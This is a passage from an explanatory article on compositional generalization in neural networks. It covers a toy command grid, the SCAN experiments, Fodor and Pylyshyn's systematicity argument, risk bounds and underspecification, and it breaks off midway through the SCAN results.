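# What simple synthetic tests reveal about compositional generalization in neural networks

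## What in-distribution and compositional generalization mean

Compositional generalization means succeeding on new combinations of parts and rules that a learner has already met separately. For example, someone who knows the word "jump" and has heard "walk twice" and "run twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" without being taught it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether neural networks can do the same. Computer scientists have since tried to settle the question with synthetic tests, in which a program generates every example from explicit rules, so the tester controls exactly how the test examples differ from the training examples.

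A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Training uses a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, called the training set, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct ones. The test set is a separate collection of pairs not used in training. Synthetic tests commonly score by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if all of it matches the correct output.

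A training set is drawn from a training distribution, which gives each possible example a probability. If a program generates commands by picking uniformly at random from a list of 13, each command on the list has probability 1/13 and every other command has probability zero. In-distribution generalization is success on new examples from the training distribution, while out-of-distribution generalization is success on examples from a different one. Compositional generalization is a kind of out-of-distribution generalization in which the test contains combinations that had probability zero in training, although every part of them occurred there.

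The parts can also be things other than words, such as an object's properties or the requirements on an answer. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a small blue cube is a compositional test item if the training data never contains one. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), one case places two requirements on an answer, and the training data shows each requirement only on its own. Such tests are fair only if training included all the parts and all the rules for combining them, a condition stated in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

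### The networks

A sequence-to-sequence network takes in one string of symbols and outputs another, which may differ in length. For example, it can turn an English sentence into its German translation, or a command into the actions that carry it out. It usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input into lists of numbers. The decoder uses those numbers and the output so far to write the output one symbol at a time, until it produces a symbol that marks the end. In older, recurrent versions, the encoder reads the input word by word and updates a running summary.

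The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaces the word-by-word pass with attention. For each position in a string, the network computes how strongly every other position should count and mixes their numbers in that proportion. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and the layers are stacked. Attention carries no information about order, so the network adds a code for the position to each word's numbers. Attention relates distant words in as few steps as neighbouring ones, which should help with long and nested inputs. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Compositionality decomposed* that this might also be a handicap in relating adjacent words.

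Pretraining is a long first round of training on a huge, general collection of text, usually with the sole task of predicting missing or following words. Developers can then fine-tune the network by training it further on a particular task, or users can describe the task to it in words. Pretraining complicates tests of new combinations, because a network trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly been trained on "jump twice", while one trained from scratch on 13 commands certainly has not. Developers often keep their training text private, which makes it hard to determine whether supposedly new test words were new, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*.

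### One grid and three tests

A simple task uses four verbs: walk, run, look and jump. Each is a primitive, one of the smallest meaningful parts of the task. A verb can appear alone or with one of three modifiers ("twice", "thrice" or "left"), which makes 16 commands. The correct output for each command is a list of actions, with LTURN for a left turn. Training covers 13 commands and leaves out the three bracketed in the grid, so "jump" appears in training only by itself. The grid is a small version of SCAN, a synthetic test that Lake and Baroni published in 2018.

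| | alone | twice | thrice | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | WALK WALK | WALK WALK WALK | LTURN WALK |
| run | RUN | RUN RUN | RUN RUN RUN | LTURN RUN |
| look | LOOK | LOOK LOOK | LOOK LOOK LOOK | LTURN LOOK |
| jump | JUMP | (JUMP JUMP) | (JUMP JUMP JUMP) | (LTURN JUMP) |

The easiest test draws new samples from the same 13 cells used in training. If the training set has 1,000 draws and the test set has another 200, every test command will have appeared in training dozens of times. A lookup table that lists the 13 commands with their outputs would score 100% without representing what "twice" does. This problem is less severe in English, where sentences vary so much that new samples seldom repeat old ones and a lookup table would fail. Even so, such a test covers only the kinds of combination already in the training data.

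In a random split of distinct commands, the tester lists each of the 16 commands once, shuffles the list, and puts 13 in training and 3 in the test. The lookup table now scores zero because no test command is on its list, and a network that scores well must have carried something over from one command to another. How much it must carry over depends on which commands are held out. There are 560 ways to choose the three test commands, and only 4 of them leave a verb with no modifiers in training. In the other 556, every verb appears in training with at least one modifier. If the training set contains "jump left" and "jump thrice", it offers direct evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, so "jump twice" requires little further generalization.

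The structured split deliberately removes that evidence by testing on exactly the three bracketed cells. No training example puts "jump" next to another word. To produce JUMP JUMP, the network has to treat "twice" as an operation that applies to any verb, including one never paired with it in training. The 13 examples fit equally well with the rule that "twice" doubles every verb except "jump", so success also depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the same point about networks that predict how an action will change a physical scene. Two such networks can agree on everything in the training data and disagree on new combinations.

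Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating fresh draws and the random split as the same test. People call both random and in-distribution, and in large collections of natural text they differ only slightly, because few sentences occur twice. In a small synthetic language, however, a lookup table scores 100% on fresh draws and zero on the random split. A claim that a network "generalizes in distribution" may therefore mean that it reproduced commands from training or that it did a fair amount of recombining, and a later failure on a structured split means something different in each case.

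Networks can score much lower on a structured split than on a random one, as Hupkes and colleagues found in 2019. They built an artificial language of nested string edits, in which "repeat A B C" yields A B C A B C, and generated about 100,000 distinct examples. On a random split, a Transformer got 92% of outputs exactly right. When the researchers kept four particular pairs of functions out of training and tested on commands that contained them, its accuracy fell to 72%, and a recurrent network's fell from 79% to 53%. The drop surprised them because they had designed the language so that even the random split would require recombination for high accuracy. One explanation they offered is that the networks had learned frequent pairs of functions as single units, which doesn't help with new pairs. The researchers trained the networks from scratch with settings borrowed from earlier work, and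 they warned against reading the scores as general facts about the three designs they tried.

Under a strict reading of the definition, a random split of distinct combinations is a compositional test, because the test combinations had probability zero in training, and many studies have used it as one. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, blame the field's inconsistent findings on ad hoc splits, often random partitions. Their own experiments chain simple text functions, such as sorting a string or extracting its vowels, and resemble the three tests on the grid. Small Transformers scored between 90% and 100% on new strings for chains from the training set. The researchers then tested new chains, first with a random split and then with the added restriction that no test chain could compute the same overall function as any training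 chain. Under that restriction, the accuracy of networks trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero.

The reason is that a new chain can compute the same function as one seen in training. Suppose the grid also had the word "doubly", and training included "jump doubly". A network could then get "jump twice" right by treating "twice" and "doubly" as interchangeable, without learning a general doubling operation. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if the mapping from input to output is new, not just the sequence of words. The 16 cells meet this stricter standard because no two have the same output.

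### Other ways for a test to differ from training

New combinations are only one way that test data can fall outside the training distribution. A 2022 survey by Hupkes and colleagues, which classified more than 400 papers, lists compositional generalization as one of six types. The others are generalization to new grammatical structures, to new tasks, to new languages and to new domains, and robustness to accidental regularities in the training data. A domain is, loosely, a body of text with its own topics or style, such as fiction, telephone calls or government documents. For example, researchers have tested whether a network that learned to judge reviews of some products can judge reviews of products that came out later, and whether a translation system that learned from edited text can translate noisy writing from an internet forum.

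Compared with the commands in the grid, "pls jump x2" would be a new style, orders to a kitchen robot would be a new domain, and "jmup twice" would be a corrupted input. A network that handles one of these may not handle another, or the bracketed cells.

Most of these tests change how likely inputs are without changing their correct outputs. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x, and p(y|x) the probability of an output y given that input. In-distribution testing leaves both the same as in training. The structured split changes only p(x), raising the probability of "jump twice" from zero in training to one third in testing, while its correct output stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A change in p(y|x) is a different problem, because the correct output for the same input changes. The survey's example is the sentence "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review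 of software and praise in a review of mascara.

Papers use these terms differently. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) distinguishes "compositional" tests from "out of distribution" tests, and uses the second label only when no component of the test transformation occurred in training. Under the definitions above, both kinds of test are out-of-distribution, and only tests built from familiar parts are compositional.

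### Systematicity, productivity and three further abilities

Systematicity is the ability to use a known part in every role that similar parts can fill. The structured split on "jump" tests it, and so would asking whether someone who knows "brown dog" and "black cat" understands "brown cat". In 2019 Hupkes and colleagues distinguished it from four other abilities that are often called compositionality, and devised a test for each using their language of string edits.

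Productivity is the ability to handle longer or more deeply nested combinations than those in training. If the grid had the word "and", a network might train on commands with two clauses and face a test with six. In the test by Hupkes and colleagues, training commands had up to eight functions and test commands had at least nine, and their Transformer got half of the outputs right. Systematicity and productivity can occur separately, and *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) stresses that a productive network need not have compositional rules. It presents evidence that networks could extend subtle grammatical patterns to new forms while showing no convincing signs of such rules.

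Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym, such as "jump" with "leap", leaves the output unchanged. The test compares a network's two outputs with each other, regardless of whether either is correct. The Transformer's outputs matched in 98% of cases when word and synonym had been equally common in training, and in 90% when the synonym had occurred only in the simplest commands. The 90% overstates how well the network had grasped the synonymy, because much of the agreement came from getting both commands right separately. Among the pairs in this harder condition with at least one wrong output, only 34% matched.

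Localism means working out the inner parts of an expression first and then using only their results, as in arithmetic, where 14 − (2 + 3) becomes 14 − 5. Hupkes and colleagues fed each network the innermost piece of a command, replaced that piece with the network's answer, and repeated this until nothing remained to compute. The Transformer's final answer matched its answer to the whole command only 54% of the time. In the typical failure, a network could handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although both have the same output because "echo" just repeats the last letter. No string in the training commands was longer than five letters.

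Finally, overgeneralization is applying a rule where an exception holds, as children do when they say "goed". To test for it on the grid, one could plant an exception in the training data, such as "look thrice" yielding a single LOOK. A learner that still outputs LOOK LOOK LOOK for a while has evidently learned the rule. When overgeneralization peaked, the 2019 Transformer gave the rule's output for 88% of the planted exceptions. The researchers counted this in the network's favour, but added that a good learner must eventually master the exceptions.

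These distinctions are still in use. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four of the five to newer designs and omits localism only because its models are local by construction on the relevant material. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) explains that researchers treat good performance on such tests as an indication of compositional ability because a grammar like the one that generated the data would solve them easily. This infers ability from behaviour, which was not the subject of the argument that gave systematicity its name.

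### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of using neural networks as a theory of the mind. Their central observation is that certain abilities come together. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Someone who learned a language from an enormous phrase book could memorize some pages and not others, and so know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that it is raining, whereas no native speaker has such gaps.

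Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by the fact that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and "saw" is a verb that takes a noun phrase on either side, then anyone who has mastered the pattern can understand both "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John". They argue that the same holds for thought. A symbolic system, one that stores and manipulates structured expressions, represents the first sentence as something like SAW(John, Mary), which contains the relation and both people as separate pieces. The same process can also build SAW(Mary, John). In a network, however, the unit or pattern of activity that represents one sentence can exist without any counterpart for the other. Networks therefore allow what Fodor and Pylyshyn call punctate minds, collections of unrelated abilities with arbitrary gaps. Since such minds do not seem to occur, they conclude that a theory that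 permits them leaves out something basic, and that a network could at best be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

An older argument, from productivity, holds that people can understand indefinitely many sentences, and that finite means allow this only by recombining parts. Opponents could reply that nobody actually understands more than finitely many. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only ordinary short sentences. But it also assumes that a word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are exceptions, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are.

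The weakest point is probably the claim that symbolic systems are automatically systematic, since one can write a symbolic system that allows only John as the subject of "sees". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede this and defend a more modest claim, that symbolic systems are systematic by default and need extra, unmotivated rules to produce a gap. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, instead attacked the picture of networks. They objected that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. *Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma for that reply: networks that cannot explain systematicity fail as a theory of the mind, and networks that explain it by implementing a symbolic system are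 not an alternative to one. By 1994 researchers had proposed quite a few networks as answers to the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they answered it.

Part of the difficulty is that most experiments measure behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation. They never denied that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: a sees a, a sees b, b sees a, b sees b. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than three, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know.

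Behaviour can still help to tell a list from a rule. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal by the philosopher Gareth Evans. In his toy language, 10 names and 10 predicates form 100 sentences, which a speaker might have learned as 100 separate facts or as 20 words and a rule. To find out which, one can teach the speaker one sentence with a new name and check whether the other nine predicates now work with that name too. The "jump" test works the same way with different words, and a network that outputs JUMP JUMP passes it. Meeting the 1988 challenge would also require showing why a network with that design and training was bound to pass, and Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that nobody has done so yet.

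## What theory says a test from the training distribution can and cannot settle

Let P be the training distribution, and let the loss be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong an output is. Under exact match, the loss is always 0 or 1. The risk of a network f under P, written R(f, P), is its average loss on examples from P, and a score on a test drawn from P estimates it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a low measured risk as a contract about average performance on future data from P. A claim about new combinations concerns R(f, Q), where Q is the distribution of the structured test, so how well a test from P supports that claim depends on how tightly R(f, P) limits R(f, Q).

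### The risk bound

The two risks can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of examples:

|R(f, P) − R(f, Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance between P and Q is the total probability that must be moved from some examples to others to turn P into Q. Moving it changes the average loss by at most that amount. Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over the 13 training commands in the 16-cell grid, and Q spreads it evenly over all 16. Then 3/16 of the probability moves, and a network with no errors under P must get at least 13/16 of the commands right under Q. Those 13 are just the training commands. If Q covers only the three held-out commands, all the probability moves, the distance is 1, and the bound does not limit the difference in average loss.

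Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of carrying a model from one distribution to another, have derived sharper bounds. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), these typically add three terms: the risk on the training distribution, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and a term for how well any single function could do on both, which one cannot determine from the available data. These bounds don't help with the structured split. The refined bound in *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) reverts to the total variation distance when the two distributions share no inputs. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) adds a separate term for unshared inputs, the worst error feasible on them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes more generally that when the distributions overlap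 too little, it may be impossible to estimate the test risk consistently without further assumptions.

Two functions on the grid show why. Suppose f applies the rules everywhere, while g does the same for "walk", "run" and "look" but ignores any modifier after "jump", so that "jump twice" yields a single JUMP. The two functions agree on all 13 training commands and differ on all three held-out ones. Both have zero risk under P, so even a million fresh draws from P would not separate them. Under Q, the risk of f is 0 and the risk of g is 1. Even if every output has to be one of the 16 action lists in the grid, 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 functions, including f and g, fit the training commands perfectly, and only f gets all three new commands right.

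Inductive bias determines which of these functions a network learns, so theorists studying compositional generalization look for combinations of inductive bias and training data that leave only one possible function.

### When the answer is a sum

Suppose each command has a price instead of an action list. Every verb carries a charge, every form (alone, twice, thrice, left) carries a charge, and the price is their sum. If "walk" costs 2, "walk twice" costs 5 and "jump" costs 7, then "jump twice" must cost 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, because the charges for "walk" and "alone" cancel:

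(jump + alone) + (walk + twice) − (walk + alone) = jump + twice

With n verbs and m forms, there are n + m charges. But adding 1 to every verb's charge and subtracting 1 from every form's charge leaves all the prices the same, so the prices depend on only n + m − 1 independent numbers. Each training cell gives one equation, so at least n + m − 1 cells are needed, and that many are enough if they are connected.

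We can check whether the training cells are connected by drawing a dot for each verb and each form, and a line for each training cell that joins its verb to its form. The cells are connected if the lines give a path between any two dots. If they are connected, and each cell's value is the sum of one number for its verb and one for its form, we can set one of these numbers to zero and find the rest by following the lines, subtracting the known number from the cell's value at each step. In the 4 × 4 grid, seven training cells can be enough to determine the other nine, for example the whole "walk" row and the whole "alone" column.

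Economists use the same model for wages, with one term for the worker and one for the firm. Workers who change employers link the firms. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, show that if the graph is connected, the solution is unique once a zero point is fixed. If the graph is disconnected, each connected piece needs its own zero point, as *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) also states.

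The number of training cells alone therefore doesn't show whether the data fix every combination. Suppose eight cells, one more than the minimum, pair "walk" and "run" with "alone" and "twice", and "look" and "jump" with "thrice" and "left". These cells form two separate pieces with no words in common. Raising the scores for "look" and "jump" by any amount and lowering those for "thrice" and "left" by the same amount leaves every training total unchanged but changes the total for "jump twice". *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves that each connected piece fixes every combination of the parts it contains, and that the data fix no other combinations. It also shows that in a d × d grid, a random sample whose size grows in proportion to d log d very probably fixes all d² combinations.

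In the structured split, the 12 cells without "jump" connect the other three verbs and all four forms. The single cell "jump" alone connects "jump" to the rest, which determines the values of the three held-out cells. Without that cell, the contribution of "jump" could be anything.

For a learner restricted to sums, this split is no harder than a random one. Every dot in the full grid has four lines, so removing three cells cannot disconnect the graph. Whichever three commands are held out, of the 560 possible choices, the remaining commands still determine all the values. If a network does worse on the structured split of such a grid than on a random one, it lacks the bias toward sums, because the training data were sufficient.

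It is harder to establish from the data whether the prices really are sums. Seven connected cells fit a sum whatever their prices are, so they provide no check. Thirteen cells provide six checks, but all six concern "walk", "run" and "look". Nothing in training tests whether "jump" combines as the others do, which is why g fits so well.

Similar reasoning can work when parts are combined in ways other than addition. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) extends it to wages that equal a worker term plus a firm term plus a given multiple of their product. The proof divides where the price example subtracts, so it has to exclude cases in which a factor is zero. Likewise, with action lists, comparing WALK with WALK WALK shows what "twice" does to "jump", provided "twice" does the same thing to every verb.

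### Guarantees for networks with the right structure

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general result and tests it on images of two sprites (simple coloured shapes) on a black background. The network receives the position, shape, size and colour of each sprite and has to draw the picture. The paper writes the picture as C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ describe the sprites, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them separately, and the composition function C lays one drawing over the other.

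Their theorem gives conditions under which a network that matches the true pictures on the training distribution must also match them on new combinations. The network has to use the same C as the process that made the pictures. Every value of each sprite's description has to occur in training, though not every pairing. The front sprite can hide the back one, so each pixel of the back sprite must be visible in at least one training picture. The remaining conditions are technical. The functions must be smooth, and the network's drawings of the separate sprites must be correct at one starting point.

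In the main experiment, the 100,000 training pictures varied one sprite at a time while the other stayed in a base setting, much like the "walk" row and "alone" column. The researchers scored the networks by R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for a network no better than always drawing the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on new pictures from the training distribution and −0.500 over the full range of combinations. A network of about the same size, built from two drawing parts and a fixed overlay, scored 0.957 and 0.951. The in-distribution scores differed by only 0.009, so they did not reveal the large gap over the full range. The ordinary network had enough capacity for the task, because it scored 0.931 over the full range when it trained on random combinations.

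The theorem assumes a great deal. Wiedemer and colleagues consider a known C roughly realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language, where a learner has to discover how the parts combine. Their networks also received a correct description of every training picture. The guarantee requires a perfect match on the training distribution. In the grid, a network restricted to sums that gets only the price of "jump" wrong has a risk of just 1/13 under P, yet it will get all three held-out prices wrong. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. One variant that allowed transparent pixels violated the visibility condition and still generalized.

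Other researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) proves a similar result for pictures that are sums of parts, when the learner must also infer the hidden variables. Mahajan and colleagues object that such models allow only one picture per combination. In their own model, each attribute adds a term to a score for how improbable a picture is, so one combination can have many pictures.

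Their running example is photographs of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, with one of the four pairings missing from training. Ordinary training teaches a classifier that the missing pairing has probability zero, which is true under P but not under Q. Their method trains a classifier with additive scores and then corrects for the change in probabilities. In a simulation with four clusters of points, one missing from training, their method classified the missing cluster well and ordinary training failed.

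Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, allow more complex interactions by assuming that high-level concepts break down into simpler ones that recur in similar contexts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* applies the approach to language models' written reasoning, and gives conditions under which the hidden modules behind it can be identified from the data. In vision, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) starts from networks that generalize and argues that they must represent concepts additively. Most of these results assume either a network that already has a suitable structure or training that recovers one, so they do not establish what an ordinary network will do.

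### What ordinary training tends to produce

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied this problem for kernel models. A kernel model uses a fixed transformation to turn the input into a large set of features, and training adjusts only the weights used to add them up. Very wide networks behave approximately like this. The researchers assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They regard this as the best case for compositional generalization.

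For inputs with two components, such a model's output on a training example is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂), where f₁ and f₂ each give a value for one component and f₁₂ gives a value for the pair. The pair term lets the model memorize any set of training answers. A new pair has no learned pair term, so the output is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), whether or not the task is additive. The model therefore cannot infer from A = B and B = C that A = C, because whether two items are equivalent is not a sum of one value per item. With three components, the model can also use terms for pairs that appeared in training, so it can solve more tasks.

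Even on sums, the model can go wrong when the data determine the answer. In one example, each component had a value from −4 to 4 and the target was the sum of two values. Training covered the 17 pairs that contained a zero, which is exactly the n + m − 1 cells that fix all 81. The model learned those 17 perfectly and then underestimated every other sum by the same proportion. Gradient descent, the usual training method, had spread the weight over all the available features, including those for whole pairs, and that part of the answer was missing on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. The model's output is the correct sum multiplied by

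m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values whose entire row and column are in the training set, and S measures how strongly the features represent single components. S is at most 1/2, a value it reaches when the features contain nothing about pairs. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is 2/3, and a sum of 6 comes out as 4. With p = 3 it comes out as about 5.1. In very deep networks with random weights, the pair features take over completely and the model becomes a lookup table.

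The other failure they describe is a shortcut. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the category. The hardest training set left out every case in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. In the remaining data, the context alone predicted the right category two times out of three. A model that relied on the context and memorized the exceptions could fit all the training data, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer in every held-out case. Depending on the features, the models scored either 100% or 0%.

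Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks, including Transformers, on pairs of pictures of digits or objects. These networks also underestimated new sums, and the error shrank with larger training sets, as the formula predicts. They scored below chance on the hardest context task. The results matched the theory only qualitatively, and the theory gives no bounds on the errors of real networks, whose features change during training. It also doesn't cover outputs of variable length, such as action lists. The researchers did not test large language models.

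### Linzen's critique and underspecification

Shortcuts of this kind also affected how the field measured progress on natural language. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) criticized a routine he called "pretraining-agnostic identically distributed" (PAID) evaluation. In this routine, developers pretrain a network on as much text as they like, fine-tune it on a benchmark's training set, and test it on a random portion of the same collection.

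Linzen also objects to comparing networks without accounting for the text they were pretrained on. He estimates that leading networks went from 3.3 billion words of pretraining text for BERT in 2018 to about 130 billion for T5 a year later, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A leaderboard that ignores these differences compares budgets and text collections as well as network designs. This matters mainly to those who, like Linzen, want machines to learn as efficiently as people do.

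Linzen's objection to the random split also applies to benchmarks in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Paid workers wrote many of the contradictions by inserting "not", and networks learned to answer "contradiction" when they met a negation. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", where the second sentence follows from the first. A random split puts the same pattern in the test set, so the shortcut still raises the score. T5 scored 88.9% on a leading collection of such benchmarks, against 89.8% for people, but Linzen considered the comparison arguably unfair because the networks had seen hundreds of thousands of examples of each dataset's quirks. He recommended that experts write tests that are hard to solve by shortcuts, and that networks not be fine-tuned on the benchmark itself.

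D'Amour and colleagues distinguished two explanations for such failures. One is that a shortcut improves predictions under P. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network that diagnosed lesions from photographs relied on the marks. The best predictor for those photographs would also use the marks, so we would expect every well-trained copy of the network to have the same defect.

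In other cases, a sound predictor and a flawed one score equally well under P, and the training procedure provides no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified, by analogy with a system of equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. The price grid in two pieces is literally such a system. The choice between the functions f and g is also underspecified, because the exception for "jump" does not improve performance in training.

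The two explanations predict different results when the same network is retrained. Under underspecification, copies that differ only in their random starting values or the order of their training examples should score alike on P but differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in all four areas they examined: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Other researchers found evidence of it in fine-tuned copies of BERT. A structured test of one trained copy may therefore reflect chance in training as much as the network's design. D'Amour and colleagues also found signs that it is possible to favour sounder predictors without losing accuracy on P.

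### Whether broader training data closes the gap

One reply is that a network trained on most of the web will rarely meet a realistic input outside its training distribution. A sound argument supports this reply. If no input is more than w times as likely under the test distribution Q as under the training distribution P, then the test risk R(f, Q) is at most w times the training risk R(f, P). With w = 2, a training risk of 1% guarantees a test risk of at most 2%.

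But w can be very large for rare combinations, so a low error rate on the training distribution guarantees little about them, even though the distribution includes them. Suppose a network errs on one training example in ten thousand, and a certain command makes up one example in a million. The network could fail every time on that command and on 99 others equally rare without exceeding its overall error rate.

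The number of combinations also grows faster than any collection of text can. Ten slots with ten options each give ten billion combinations. If the answer is a sum of one term per slot, 91 well-chosen examples are enough to determine the answer for every combination, by the same calculation that gave 7 of 16. Broad data can therefore help a great deal by linking the parts, but only if the network recombines them.

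Controlled experiments give the reply mixed support. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied both the amount of training data for image networks and the variety of concepts in it, and reports accuracy drops of 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. Performance on these combinations improved when the number of classes rose and the dataset size stayed fixed. That favours variety over volume, although each concept also appeared in more combinations as the number of classes grew. The paper also proves that two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalization if the network represents concepts additively.

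## The SCAN experiments on small networks trained from scratch

The 16-command grid is a small part of SCAN. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) used SCAN to test recurrent networks of the kind that then dominated machine translation. They trained every network from scratch on SCAN alone.

### From commands to actions

SCAN has 13 input words: four verbs (walk, look, run, jump), "turn", two directions (left, right), and six words that build longer commands (opposite, around, twice, thrice, and, after). It has six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, and the turns LTURN and RTURN. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates as follows:

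1. "And" joins two clauses. Each clause has its own translation, and the first one's actions come first.
2. "Jump left" means one left turn and then a jump. "Opposite" asks for a turn to face backward, which takes two left turns, so "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "Thrice" repeats the rest of its clause three times, so "walk thrice" becomes WALK WALK WALK.
4. The full output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

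If "after" replaced "and", the three WALKs would come first. "Around" produces the longest outputs because it requires four turns, each followed by the action. "Jump around left" therefore takes eight actions, and "jump around left thrice" takes 24.

A small grammar generates all the commands. Four verbs can stand alone or take one of six endings (left, right, opposite left, opposite right, around left, around right), which makes 28 phrases. A fifth verb, "turn", must take an ending, which adds six more phrases for a total of 34. Each phrase can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 clauses. A command is either one clause or two clauses joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct output.

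### 180 architectures

Lake and Baroni compared three types of recurrent network. The simple type rewrites its whole running summary at every word. The other two, LSTM and GRU, have gates that control how much of the old summary survives each step. They tested each type with and without attention, with one or two layers, with five layer sizes from 25 to 400 units, and with three levels of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorization. This gave 180 architectures (3 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 3). They trained each one five times per experiment from different random starting values and averaged the exact-match scores.

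Each training run consisted of 100,000 presentations of commands from the training set. The best architecture overall was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention. It got more than 99.5% of its training commands right in every key experiment, so failure to learn the training data does not explain its test failures.

For each test, the paper reports this network's score and the best score among all 180 architectures. The best score slightly overstates performance, because the paper selects that architecture by its test score. This makes a low best score stronger evidence of failure, since no architecture in the search did better.

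### The random split

In the first experiment, the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands and were tested on the other 20%. The best architecture got 99.8% right, but simple recurrent networks without attention never got above 1.5%, and did equally badly on their training data.

The researchers then retrained the best overall network on fewer distinct commands but kept the number of presentations the same. When trained on 1% of the commands, about 210, the network got roughly 5% of new commands right. It got 54% right with 2% of the commands, and 93% right with 4%, which is fewer than 850 commands.

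These test commands were new combinations of clauses seen in training. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was in the test set, and each of its two clauses occurred 83 times in training as part of other commands. But the parts that needed recombining were large, since they were whole clauses. Even the 2% training set contained every clause in its test commands, each an average of eight times.

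A learner could therefore do very well by treating the 102 clauses as unanalysed phrases, like entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, and learning only how "and" and "after" join them. It would get the whole random split right without representing what "twice" means. The grammar determines what such a phrase-book learner would score on the other splits too, which gives a yardstick for the networks:

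| Test | Distinct training commands | Test commands | Best of 180 architectures | Best overall network | Phrase-book learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Longer outputs | 16,990 | 3,920 | 20.8% | 13.8% | 19.8% |
| "Turn left" seen only alone | 19,702 | 1,208 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 32.9% |
| "Jump" seen only alone | 13,204 | 7,706 | 1.2% | 0.08% | 4.2% |

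### Longer action sequences

The second experiment tested productivity. Training included every command that takes up to 22 actions, and the test used the rest, which take 24 to 48. The best architecture, a small GRU with attention, got 20.8% right.

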